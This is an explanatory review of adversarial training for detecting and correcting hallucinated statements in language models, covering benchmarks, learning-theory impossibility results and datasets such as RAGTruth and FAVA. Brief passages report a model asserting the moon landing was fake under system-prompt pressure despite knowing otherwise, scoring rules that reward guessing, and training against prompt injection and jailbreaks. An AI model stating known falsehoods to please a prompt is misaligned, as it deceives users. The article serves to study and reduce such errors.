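# Adversarial training against hallucinated content: teaching language models to detect and correct false statements

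## Hallucinated content and what adversarial training against it means

A hallucination is fluent output from a language model that is false or unsupported by its source. Examples include an invented court case, a wrong capital city, and a sentence in a summary with no basis in the original article. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting likely continuations of a text, which may be false. A modern model's false sentences read just like its true ones. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that the errors of earlier language models were often obvious nonsense.

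In adversarial training against hallucinated content, researchers write or collect false statements that a language model is likely to get wrong, pair each with the right response, and train the model on the pairs so that it learns to flag, correct or withdraw falsehoods. The term "adversarial training" comes from image recognition, where the idea has a precise mathematical form. The idea is the same for language models, but it is defined much less precisely.

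Adversarial training spans several of the usual categories of hallucination research. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort research into causes, detection, mitigation (repairing an output that already contains the error) and prevention (changing data or training so that fewer errors arise). Adversarial training counts as prevention under this scheme because it changes the training, but it often trains models to detect or repair errors. The scheme allows a study to belong to several categories at once, as most work on this subject does.

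### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A factual error is a claim that is false, regardless of any source text. One of Alansari and Luqman's examples is a model that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness error is a claim that contradicts the source text given to the model, or that a reader cannot verify from it. In another of their examples, the source is a passage about plastic pollution harming marine life and disrupting ocean ecosystems. Asked what harms plastic pollution does, the model answers that it disrupts recycling in cities. This is a faithfulness error even if it is true, because the passage doesn't mention recycling.

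A claim can be a factual error without being a faithfulness error, and vice versa. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text doesn't mention. The addition is a faithfulness error even though the date may well be right. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in the original article contains a factual error but no faithfulness error.

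The difference matters for training because the two labels require different evidence. An annotator can label a claim as unfaithful just by comparing it with the source, but labeling it as factually wrong requires knowing the facts, which go out of date. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when a lookup returns 5.00%. The same statement could have been correct a few months earlier.

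Alansari and Luqman follow an earlier, broader taxonomy that also counts an answer as unfaithful if it ignores the user's instruction or contains faulty reasoning, such as giving 50 as the value of 5+5×5. The narrower sense, which compares a claim with its source, is more useful here because a second person can check the label.

### How often current models hallucinate

Laboratories publish figures with each release, but these measure different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, gives a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without web search. Graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the score is the share correct minus the share incorrect. The score is not a hallucination rate, but it does limit the share of answers that can be wrong. Correct and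 incorrect answers together cannot exceed 100%, so at most 21.5% were incorrect.

The score caps errors only loosely. Out of 100 questions, a model with 57 right answers, 43 abstentions and no errors would score 0.57, and so would a model with 78 right, 21 wrong and one abstention. Anyone concerned about false statements would much prefer the first model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a real case of this divergence, in which Claude Fable 5 came first on the benchmark's accuracy component but 15th on its non-hallucination rate, which is based on how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance.

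OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different kind of sample, drawn from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checked whether the new model's answer contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set should be far higher than in ordinary use, which makes sense because the conversations were chosen for a model's earlier failure.

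A hallucination rate depends at least as much on the test, including the unit of counting, as on the model. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, AIgazine reports OpenAI's figures as 0.8% of claims incorrect and 5.8% of responses with at least one major error. Counting by response explains part of that gap, because a response with seven independent claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, has about a 5.5% chance of containing an error. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), gives 10.9% for the same model and a lower figure when web browsing is on. The two accounts probably describe different test conditions, but both are second-hand. First-hand documents also leave gaps. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

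### Where the false statement sits

A model can meet a false statement in four places, and the right response differs somewhat from one to the next.

1. The user's question. "Why did Jane Austen never finish *Pride and Prejudice*?" presupposes something false, and any direct answer accepts it.
2. A supplied document, such as a web page that a search tool has fetched, with an outdated interest rate in it.
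3. Another model's output. In a system of several agents, one may pass on a summary with an invented figure, and the next may build a spreadsheet on it.
4. The model's own earlier text. A wrong date in the second paragraph of an answer becomes a premise for the fifth.

Laboratories already test some of these individually. An earlier Anthropic system card listed separate evaluations for factual hallucinations, false premises and input hallucinations. Anthropic uses "input hallucination" for a faithfulness error in which the model invents or materially misrepresents the contents of files, tool outputs or past user turns, even though the document itself may be accurate.

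The fourth place raises the difficulty that a model trained on synthetic errors may not learn to recognise on-policy ones. A synthetic error is a false statement, or a wrong step in an argument, that someone wrote on purpose. An on-policy error is one that the model in training produces in its own ordinary output. Synthetic errors are easy to produce, and their author knows where the mistake is, but only experiments can settle whether practising on them teaches a model to recognise the kind it makes itself.

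### From altered pixels to false sentences

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. An adversarial example, in the general sense, is an input that someone builds or selects because the model is likely to get it wrong. The best-known one comes from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who in 2014 added faint patterned noise to a photograph of a panda and got a network to label it a gibbon with 99% confidence. The natural remedy was to put such images back into the training data with the correct label. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave that remedy its standard form in 2017:

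$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner step, the max, an adversary takes an image *x* with its correct label *y* from the data *D* and searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the loss *L* (the penalty for a wrong answer) as large as possible for the current network *f*. In the outer step, the min, training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. The adjusted network has new weak points, so the adversary searches again, and the two steps alternate. In Madry's experiments on small colour photographs, ε allowed each colour value to move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

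The bound ε keeps changes small enough that the correct label still applies. An image of a panda with every pixel shifted by 8 steps still shows a panda, so nobody has to check the new image and label it again. The bound also allows for certified defences, which prove that no change within the bound can alter the output.

Now replace the image with a sentence. "*Pride and Prejudice* appeared in 1813" is true. Swap the last two digits and it is false. Swap "appeared" for "came out" and it remains true, although more letters have changed. Distance between sentences therefore carries almost no information about truth, and no ε exists inside which the label is safe. For a detector, meaning a model that judges whether a statement is false or unsupported, the objective has to look more like this:

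$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\Big[\max_{s\in G(c)} L\big(f_\theta(s,c),\,y(s,c)\big)\Big]$$

Here *c* is a context, such as a source passage or a topic. The generator is a model that writes the false statements for training, and *G(c)* is the set of statements it can write about *c*. Only the generator's range and any rules the researchers impose on it now limit the adversary. The label, previously a constant *y*, is now a function *y(s,c)* that somebody must work out for each statement.

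That second change creates a problem that the bound on pixel changes prevents in the image case. If researchers reward the generator whenever the detector passes one of its "false" statements, the generator can earn the reward by writing a statement that is true. The detector is right to pass it, but the pass is recorded as a miss, and training then pushes the detector to label a true statement false. With sentences, only fact-checking can prevent this. Researchers want the generator to produce hard negatives, which are false statements plausible enough that current detectors often miss them.

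In practice, few people come close to solving the inner maximisation. Many write a set of false statements once and train on it. Others keep only the statements that fool the current detector, or let the generator adapt as the detector improves. These methods are all called adversarial training, and this loose usage is probably too established to change. In its full sense, the term means training a model on adversarial examples paired with the right responses, and renewing the examples as the model improves.

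OpenAI applies something close to the full idea to a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI describes training Astra against an automated attacker while preserving its ability to carry out legitimate tasks, and reports that Astra's success rate against planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In separate tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This is a form of out-of-distribution test, meaning a test on data from a source, task or error type absent from training. These results are encouraging for adversarial training in general, but they apply only partly to false statements. The outcome of an injection is comparatively easy to judge because evaluators can check whether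 the agent followed the planted instruction, whereas a false sentence about an interest rate gives them no such action to check.

In 2023 Yao and colleagues connected the two subjects more literally by proposing that hallucinations are themselves adversarial examples. They altered prompts token by token, guided by the model's gradients, until open models produced false statements chosen in advance. Some of the prompts that worked were meaningless strings. The experiment showed that a deliberate search can trigger hallucinations, but not that everyday hallucinations arise in the same way. These occur in response to ordinary questions, so the proposal is now mainly of historical interest.

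### What the model learns to do, and by which training

Detection is the most basic skill. It means judging whether a statement is false or unsupported, sometimes by checking it against a source. The detector may be a separate language model, the same model under a different prompt, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property such as likely falsehood from a model's internal activations. Correction also requires the model to replace the false statement with a true one and leave the surrounding true statements unchanged. Withdrawal means dropping the claim without replacing it, and is called abstention if it happens before the model has answered. It is the right response when the model can detect a problem but can't correct it.

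Being able to detect false statements does not give a model the other skills. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. When the system prompt steered it that way, the model claimed in its answer that the moon landing was fake, even though it had identified the claim as false in its reasoning text. Anthropic also found that another model, Opus 5, gave a surprising number of confident answers on points where it was unsure. A better detector would not obviously have helped in either case.

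Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach any of these skills. The training set pairs inputs with desired outputs, such as a paragraph containing a false date and the same paragraph with the date corrected. Training raises the probability of each desired output, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This teaches the model to imitate good answers, but the training doesn't include the model's own attempts or show what makes a similar answer bad.

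Preference training supplies the contrast. Each example holds one input and two answers, a preferred one and a rejected one, and a deliberately false answer makes a convenient reject. The most common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss for one example is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\Big]\Big)$$

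where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> a frozen copy from before training, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference in brackets. The loss falls as the model, relative to the frozen copy, shifts probability from the rejected answer towards the preferred one. Only the gap counts, so the loss can improve even while the preferred answer itself becomes less likely.

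In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, so the errors it learns from are on-policy. OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The scoring rule strongly affects whether a model learns to guess or abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, so answering beats abstaining only when *p* is above one half. If the penalty rises to 3 points, the threshold rises to three quarters. With no penalty, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, so training encourages the model to guess.

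### Scoring a detector

Studies in this literature often report recall, precision and F1, with false statements as the positive class. Recall is the share of false statements that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged statements that are false. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a detector needs to do well on both to score well. F1 is still easy to inflate, since a detector that flags every statement scores 0.67 on a test where half the statements are false.

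AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to detectors that output a score instead of a verdict. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a statement or on how common false statements are.

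Precision depends heavily on that. A false alarm is a true or supported statement that the detector flags as false, or that a correcting model alters as if it were false. Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, meaning it flags a tenth of all true statements, checks 1,000 claims.

| | Half the claims false | 5% of the claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 500 | 50 |
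| False claims flagged | 450 | 45 |
| True claims | 500 | 950 |
| True claims flagged | 50 | 95 |
| All flags | 500 | 140 |
| Precision | 90% | 32% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The detector is the same in both columns. Only the mix of claims differs, but that changes its flags from nearly always right to wrong about two times in three. To regain 90% precision at the lower rate of false claims, with recall unchanged, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

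Published test sets often contain true and false statements in roughly equal numbers. This balance is convenient for training, but it makes a detector's precision higher than it would be on ordinary output from a strong model, where false statements are much rarer. If 0.8% of claims are wrong, the figure that AIgazine relays for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the same detector would have a precision of about 7%, or about fourteen false alarms for every falsehood it catches.

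## Why a detector must be shown labelled false statements

True statements are easy to collect because encyclopedias and textbooks contain millions of them, but someone has to write or find each false statement and then establish that it is false. A detector that could learn from true statements alone would save most of that work. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that this is impossible in general, even under conditions much more favourable than real ones, and that adding labelled false statements makes detection possible under those conditions. The proofs are short and show how much the result depends on its idealised setting.

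### The detection game

A detector plays against an adversary. Both know a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate sets of statements, *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub>, *L*<sub>3</sub> and so on. Each candidate contains exactly the statements that would be true in one possible world. The adversary secretly chooses one candidate, *K*, as the truth. It also chooses a set *G*, which represents everything that some language model can output. The model hallucinates if *G* contains any statement outside *K*.

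The adversary then shows the detector the members of *K* one at a time. It can choose any order and repeat members, but every member must eventually appear. After each example, the detector can check whether each of a finite number of statements is in *G*, and must then give a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It receives no feedback on whether its verdicts are correct.

The detector succeeds if it detects hallucinations in the limit, meaning that whatever *K*, *G* and order the adversary chooses, every verdict is right after some step. The detector can make any finite number of mistakes before that, and it need not know when it has made its last one. It also has unlimited computing time and error-free examples. Karbasi and colleagues made these terms generous on purpose, so that nobody could attribute an impossibility result to limited computation or errors in the data. The adversary's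 control over the order makes the task harder, but they report that the results carry over to random examples.

### Detection is as hard as identification

Their main theorem is that a collection of candidates allows detection in the limit exactly when it allows language identification in the limit. In language identification, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner sees the same stream of examples but must eventually name *K* and stick to that answer. This looks much harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict on *G*.

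Turning an identifier into a detector is easy. At step *t*, the detector takes the identifier's current guess and checks the first *t* statements in a fixed list of all possible statements. If any of them is in *G* but not in the guess, it reports a hallucination. Once the guess has settled on *K*, the detector is comparing *G* with the true statements. If *G* contains a falsehood, the search will eventually reach it, because each step checks one more statement than the last.

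Conversely, a learner can use a detector to name *K* by treating each candidate as the output of a language model and testing it for hallucination. At step *t*, the learner looks at the first *t* candidates, discards any that lack an example it has already seen or that the detector currently flags, and names the first one left. *K* itself survives both tests. The learner discards a candidate that lacks a true statement when that statement arrives. A candidate that contains all of *K* and more never conflicts with an example, but the detector must eventually flag it because the extra statements are false.

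Candidates that are too large therefore cause all the trouble. No true statement ever counts against them.

### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of candidate sets a learner can identify from true examples alone. Each candidate *L* must have a tell-tale, a finite subset of *L* that is not contained in any smaller candidate inside *L*. Once the learner has seen the whole tell-tale, it can safely guess *L*, because the truth cannot be a smaller candidate inside *L*.

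Every finite list of candidates meets this condition. To build a tell-tale for *L*, take each candidate strictly inside it and pick one member of *L* that the smaller set lacks. Some infinite lists meet it too. Suppose the "statements" are whole numbers from 1 upwards and candidate *i* is the set of multiples of *i*. The single number *i* is then a tell-tale, since any candidate containing *i* contains all its multiples. A learner can simply guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far. (Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as one where detection is impossible. That is a slip, though their theorems don't depend on it.)

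Gold's classic collection consists of every finite set of whole numbers, plus the set of all whole numbers. It fails the condition because the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale. Any finite set *T* proposed as one is itself in the collection, contains *T*, and lies strictly inside the full set.

### How the adversary wins

Let *G* be the set of all whole numbers. If *K* is finite, *G* contains numbers outside *K*, so the detector should answer "hallucinates". It should answer "does not hallucinate" if *K* is also the set of all whole numbers. Asking whether a number is in *G* doesn't help the detector tell these cases apart, because the answer is always yes. The adversary proceeds in stages.

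| The adversary shows | until the verdict is | If the stage went on for ever, *K* would be |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | hallucinates | the set containing only 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, … | does not hallucinate | all whole numbers |
| the numbers shown so far, over and over | hallucinates | the finite set of those numbers |
| the next new numbers, in order | does not hallucinate | all whole numbers |

The last two stages then alternate. If the detector ever withholds the verdict that the adversary is waiting for, the adversary stays in that stage for good. The stream is then a complete listing of a legitimate *K*, and the detector is wrong about it for ever. If the detector always obliges, the stages never stop alternating. Each counting stage adds at least one new number, so the stream as a whole lists every whole number, which makes "does not hallucinate" the right verdict. But the detector keeps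 going back to "hallucinates". (The adversary has to fix *K* at the start, but since the detector is a fixed algorithm, the adversary can simulate it and plan the whole stream in advance.)

A detector trained only on true statements cannot determine whether a statement missing from its examples is false or just has not appeared yet. More computing power or a better architecture would not change this.

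The argument applies to more than whole numbers. Gold's theorem, as restated in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021), says that identification fails for any collection that contains all the finite languages over an alphabet and at least one infinite one. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from true examples is impossible for "most" collections. That fairly describes how demanding Angluin's condition is, but nobody has shown that the possible states of the real world form a collection like Gold's rather than one like the multiples. If there were only finitely many candidates, true examples would be enough in the limit, though it could take extremely long.

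### What labels change

Now the adversary must list every possible statement, true and false, each with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in the limit is then possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered. The detector simply checks whether each statement labelled "false" is in *G*. It reports no hallucination until it finds such a statement, and reports a hallucination from then on.

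If the model never hallucinates, *G* contains no false statements and the verdict is right from the first step. If it does hallucinate, some false statement in *G* appears at some point in the list, and the verdict is right from then on. In Gold's collection, with *K* = {1, 2, 3} and *G* again the full set, the verdict is right once the first false number appears.

This rule ignores the true examples and doesn't generalise. It keeps a list of known falsehoods and looks for one that the model can output. The theorem therefore shows that labelled falsehoods carry information that true statements lack, but it doesn't show that a neural network trained on a sample of them will learn anything about falsehoods it hasn't seen.

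A detector needs the labels as well as the false statements. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that sees pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, with no indication of which. It proves that such a learner can identify strictly fewer collections than one that sees only true statements. Suppose the true statements are either *A* = {*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …} or *B* = {*b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, …}, which have nothing in common. One true example decides between them, but the pairs {*a*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>}, {*a*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>} and so on fit both equally well, however many the learner sees. Preference training avoids this problem because it marks the better answer in each pair.

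False examples also help a model that generates text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showed that an algorithm can learn from true examples alone to produce new true statements, provided the full set of true statements belongs to a countable collection of infinite candidate sets. However, the range of statements their algorithm produces narrows over time. Avoiding falsehoods means little unless the model can also say a lot, since a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a model could avoid falsehoods and still cover everything true. For a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, they proved that this is impossible for most collections, but possible for all countable ones when the learner also gets false examples.

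### Judging one statement at a time

In the game, the detector must decide whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a practical detector usually judges one statement. For a single fixed statement, detection in the limit is trivial even without false examples, because the detector can call the statement false until it appears among the true ones. This detector meets the formal standard for every collection, but it is useless because it flags every true statement it hasn't already been shown. Success in the limit is therefore too weak a standard, and a practical detector should be judged by how often it errs on new statements after a finite amount of training.

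Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked with error rates of this kind. They divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its test items come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

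$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{iiv} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate as a classifier. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing probabilities. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|*E*|, while the test presents it with probability 1/(2|*E*|), so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>. The classifier can also reject true statements. Suppose these make up a share *q* of the training distribution, and so *q*/2 of the test. The model also puts probability *q*, to within the gap δ, on the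 statements the classifier rejects. At most |*V*| of those are true, each with probability no higher than 1/|*E*|, so true statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the total and the rest falls on errors.

Suppose 20% of birthday questions concern people whose birthday the training text never gives. For these people, no classifier can be right more than half the time on average. If the model is perfect on the other 80%, err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The version of the inequality for questions uses the ratio of valid to wrong answers per question. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The model must then give a wrong date on at least 19.5% of questions, minus δ. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over the year for the unknown people has δ = 0 and errs on 19.9% of questions,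 so the bound is nearly tight.

A laboratory could estimate the 20%. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact will be new, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one that has had only its first round of training on text) to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them.

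A model can escape the bound by raising δ. If it answers "I don't know" for all the unknown people, it makes no errors, but δ rises to 0.2. The model then accepts every answer it gives, so the accepted answers have a total probability of 1. They make up only 0.8 of the training distribution, because the rest consists of the unknown people's real birthdays, which the model rejects. Base models rarely behave this way. Whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would fit the training text better, so ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. Later training can raise it again. The inequality therefore explains why base models hallucinate, but Kalai and colleagues state explicitly that it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. They attribute the persistence of hallucination largely to tests that reward guessing.

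The inequality implies that a calibrated model that rarely errs must be a good classifier, but a good classifier need not be a good generator. Labels also help little with arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Learning that a stranger was not born on 29 August rules out one date in 365 for that person and gives no information about anyone else. Misspellings follow patterns that a classifier can learn from examples, so labelled falsehoods should help most with errors of that kind. For arbitrary facts, a detector needs either the fact itself or a sign that the generating model was unsure. A low err<sub>iiv</sub> also does not guarantee that a detector will catch hard negatives, since a random error from *E* is usually much easier to spot.

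### What the theorems leave open

These results don't establish how many labelled falsehoods a laboratory needs. For random examples, Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner with both true and false examples can identify *K* with an error probability that falls exponentially, at most *C*·e<sup>−*cn*</sup> after *n* examples. But the constants depend on the unknown distribution. With *C* = 1, getting the error down to 1% takes about 460 examples if *c* is 0.01 and 4.6 billion if *c* is a billionth, and the theorem allows both. In practice, the number can be much smaller. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that two probes came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with only 250 labelled examples, while a third did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500. A probe starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which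 the learner in the theorems does not have. The *PARALLAX* figures come from a single benchmark, so they don't show how many labels a detector needs for other kinds of error.

The detector in the game can check whether any given statement is in *G*, but a real language model gives some tiny probability to practically every string. If *G* included every string with nonzero probability, it would contain practically everything, and every model would count as hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. They leave that as an open problem, along with how much computation detection requires, which the game does not account for.

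They also leave open what happens when some labels are wrong. In the worst case, one wrong label can make detection impossible. Suppose the candidates include the set of all whole numbers and the same set without 4, and *G* is the full set. A stream that labels 4 as false and everything else as true has no mistakes if *K* lacks 4, and one mistake if *K* is the full set. The two cases require opposite verdicts, but no detector can tell them apart unless someone labels 4 again. Li and colleagues found something similar for their unlabelled pairs. Some collections tolerate any finite number of corrupted pairs, but if the number of corruptions may grow without limit, however slowly, no two candidates are distinguishable. These results assume that an adversary places the errors. Human annotators err more haphazardly, and several independent labels per statement can average out much of the damage,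 so real noise is probably less harmful than the noise in the theorems.

Karbasi and colleagues describe the labels as expert feedback and take their result as support for training with human feedback. But the proof requires only correct labels and a list that eventually includes every falsehood, whether or not an expert or a human supplies them. Machine-written falsehoods could fail to meet either requirement. Some will turn out to be true and so be mislabelled, and a generator that only alters dates and numbers will never produce an invented court case. If the generator can't produce any of the model's hallucinations, the detector in the proof will keep reporting forever that the model does not hallucinate.

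## Producing the false statements and checking their labels

It is hard to get false statements that are both realistic and correctly labeled. Errors inserted deliberately are labeled from the start but may look nothing like the errors a model makes on its own, which someone has to find and label.

### Errors that models made and people marked

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known collection of real errors. It contains responses from six 2023 models that received source material with each request, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The models had to answer an everyday question from three web passages, summarise a news article, or describe a restaurant or bar from its listing and customer reviews. The 2,965 prompts produced 17,790 responses, of which 43% contained at least one hallucination.

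Annotators marked the exact words at fault. They classified each span as conflicting with the source or having no basis in it, and as evident or subtle. For example, one source said the best ultrasound pictures come from weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy, but a model wrote weeks 20 to 32, which is an evident conflict. Unsupported claims that may well be true, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards, have an extra label so that anyone training on factual errors can leave them out.

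Two annotators labelled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses, but only 78.8% at the level of spans. Annotators can also agree because both missed the same error, and this seems to have happened often. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier re-annotation of 408 samples that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Its own, larger re-annotation found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels. Part of the tenfold increase in spans may come from a stricter standard or from splitting long spans, but the original labels clearly miss many errors. In training data, each missed error is a false statement labelled as true, and a detector that catches one in testing is scored as raising a false alarm.

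Better training only partly reduces annotators' errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were about 77% accurate after two rounds of training, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark whose human labels are fine-grained enough to test a detector token by token.

RAGTruth's labels also correlate with which model wrote the text and which task it was given. In the question-answering part, 4.4% of GPT-4's responses contain a hallucination, against 51.2% for the small open model Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A detector could therefore do well by recognising the model instead of checking the statements. On Niu and colleagues' counts, a rule that flags every answer from the four open models and none from OpenAI's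 two would have 41% precision and 93% recall, without using the source. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to look for hallucinations, had 33% precision and 91% recall on their test questions. Across tasks, 69% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, but only about 30% of the answers and summaries do. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that evaluations need to take such artefacts into account.

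### Errors that models made and a machine marked

Human annotation is slow, and the annotated models go out of date. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three somewhat newer models by having the language model Qwen2.5-32B mark the unsupported spans under the original instructions. Qwen's main fault was flagging supported text, mostly in list-like answers and business descriptions. Clear misses were rare in the sample the researchers checked.

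This works when the source is at hand, but if a model answers from memory, the labeller has to search for evidence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long, detailed answers and gave them to Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Claude picked out the names, dates, citations and other entities, looked for evidence, and labelled each as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated, which probably mislabels some true but obscure facts.

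Claude's labels matched a human annotator's on 84% of 50 entities. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

As with any detector, precision falls as errors become rarer. If the model fabricates three entities in ten, just under a third of the pipeline's "false" labels would be wrong. If it fabricates one in ten, nearly two thirds would be wrong. Search-graded labels are therefore least reliable for the most accurate models, if these error rates carry over from planted errors to real ones. The method's great advantage is that it supplies on-policy errors at a scale human annotators could hardly match.

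### Errors written to order

The easiest way to produce false statements is with rules. A program finds a name, date or relation in a true sentence and swaps it for another of the same kind, turning 1813 into 1831 or "acquired" into "was acquired by". This gives the exact location of each error, but the rules don't check whether the new statement is plausible. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* that entity swaps often look unrealistic and that powerful models can easily identify them.

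Their alternative, FAVA, used prompted models to write the errors. ChatGPT first rewrote a Wikipedia passage in another genre, such as a blog post or a news report. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors of six types and tagged each one:

- a wrong entity
- a wrong relation
- a whole sentence that the evidence contradicts
- an invented thing
- a subjective judgement
- an unverifiable claim

A script removed the tags to produce the flawed passage and reversed the edits to produce the correction. This yielded 35,074 training examples and cost about $3,000.

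The models inserted one type of error at a time, because ChatGPT confused the types when a single prompt asked for several. Human raters scored 50 of the examples from 0 to 2, where 1 meant that at least half of the errors in a passage met the criterion. The average was 1.66 for following the definitions and 1.36 for realism, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for errors inserted all at once. Inserting one type at a time therefore still left a fair number of unrealistic errors. The mix of types was also artificial, since relation errors made up 20% of the inserted errors but less than 5% of those that annotators found in real output from ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat 70B.

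FAVA's generators are long obsolete, but its method is still used in specialised fields. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, applied it to questions about company finances. They merged the invented, subjective and unverifiable types, which they thought lacked clear criteria, and added wrong dates and wrong figures. They also listed four faults in the models' output: errors tagged with the wrong type, phrases replaced with identical phrases, incorrectly nested tags, and changes outside the tags that lose the original text. A script can repair the first two faults, and they discarded examples with either of the others. In a check of ten examples, GPT-4 Turbo made one unfixable mistake and Llama 4 Maverick made seven. None of these filters tests whether the inserted text is false.

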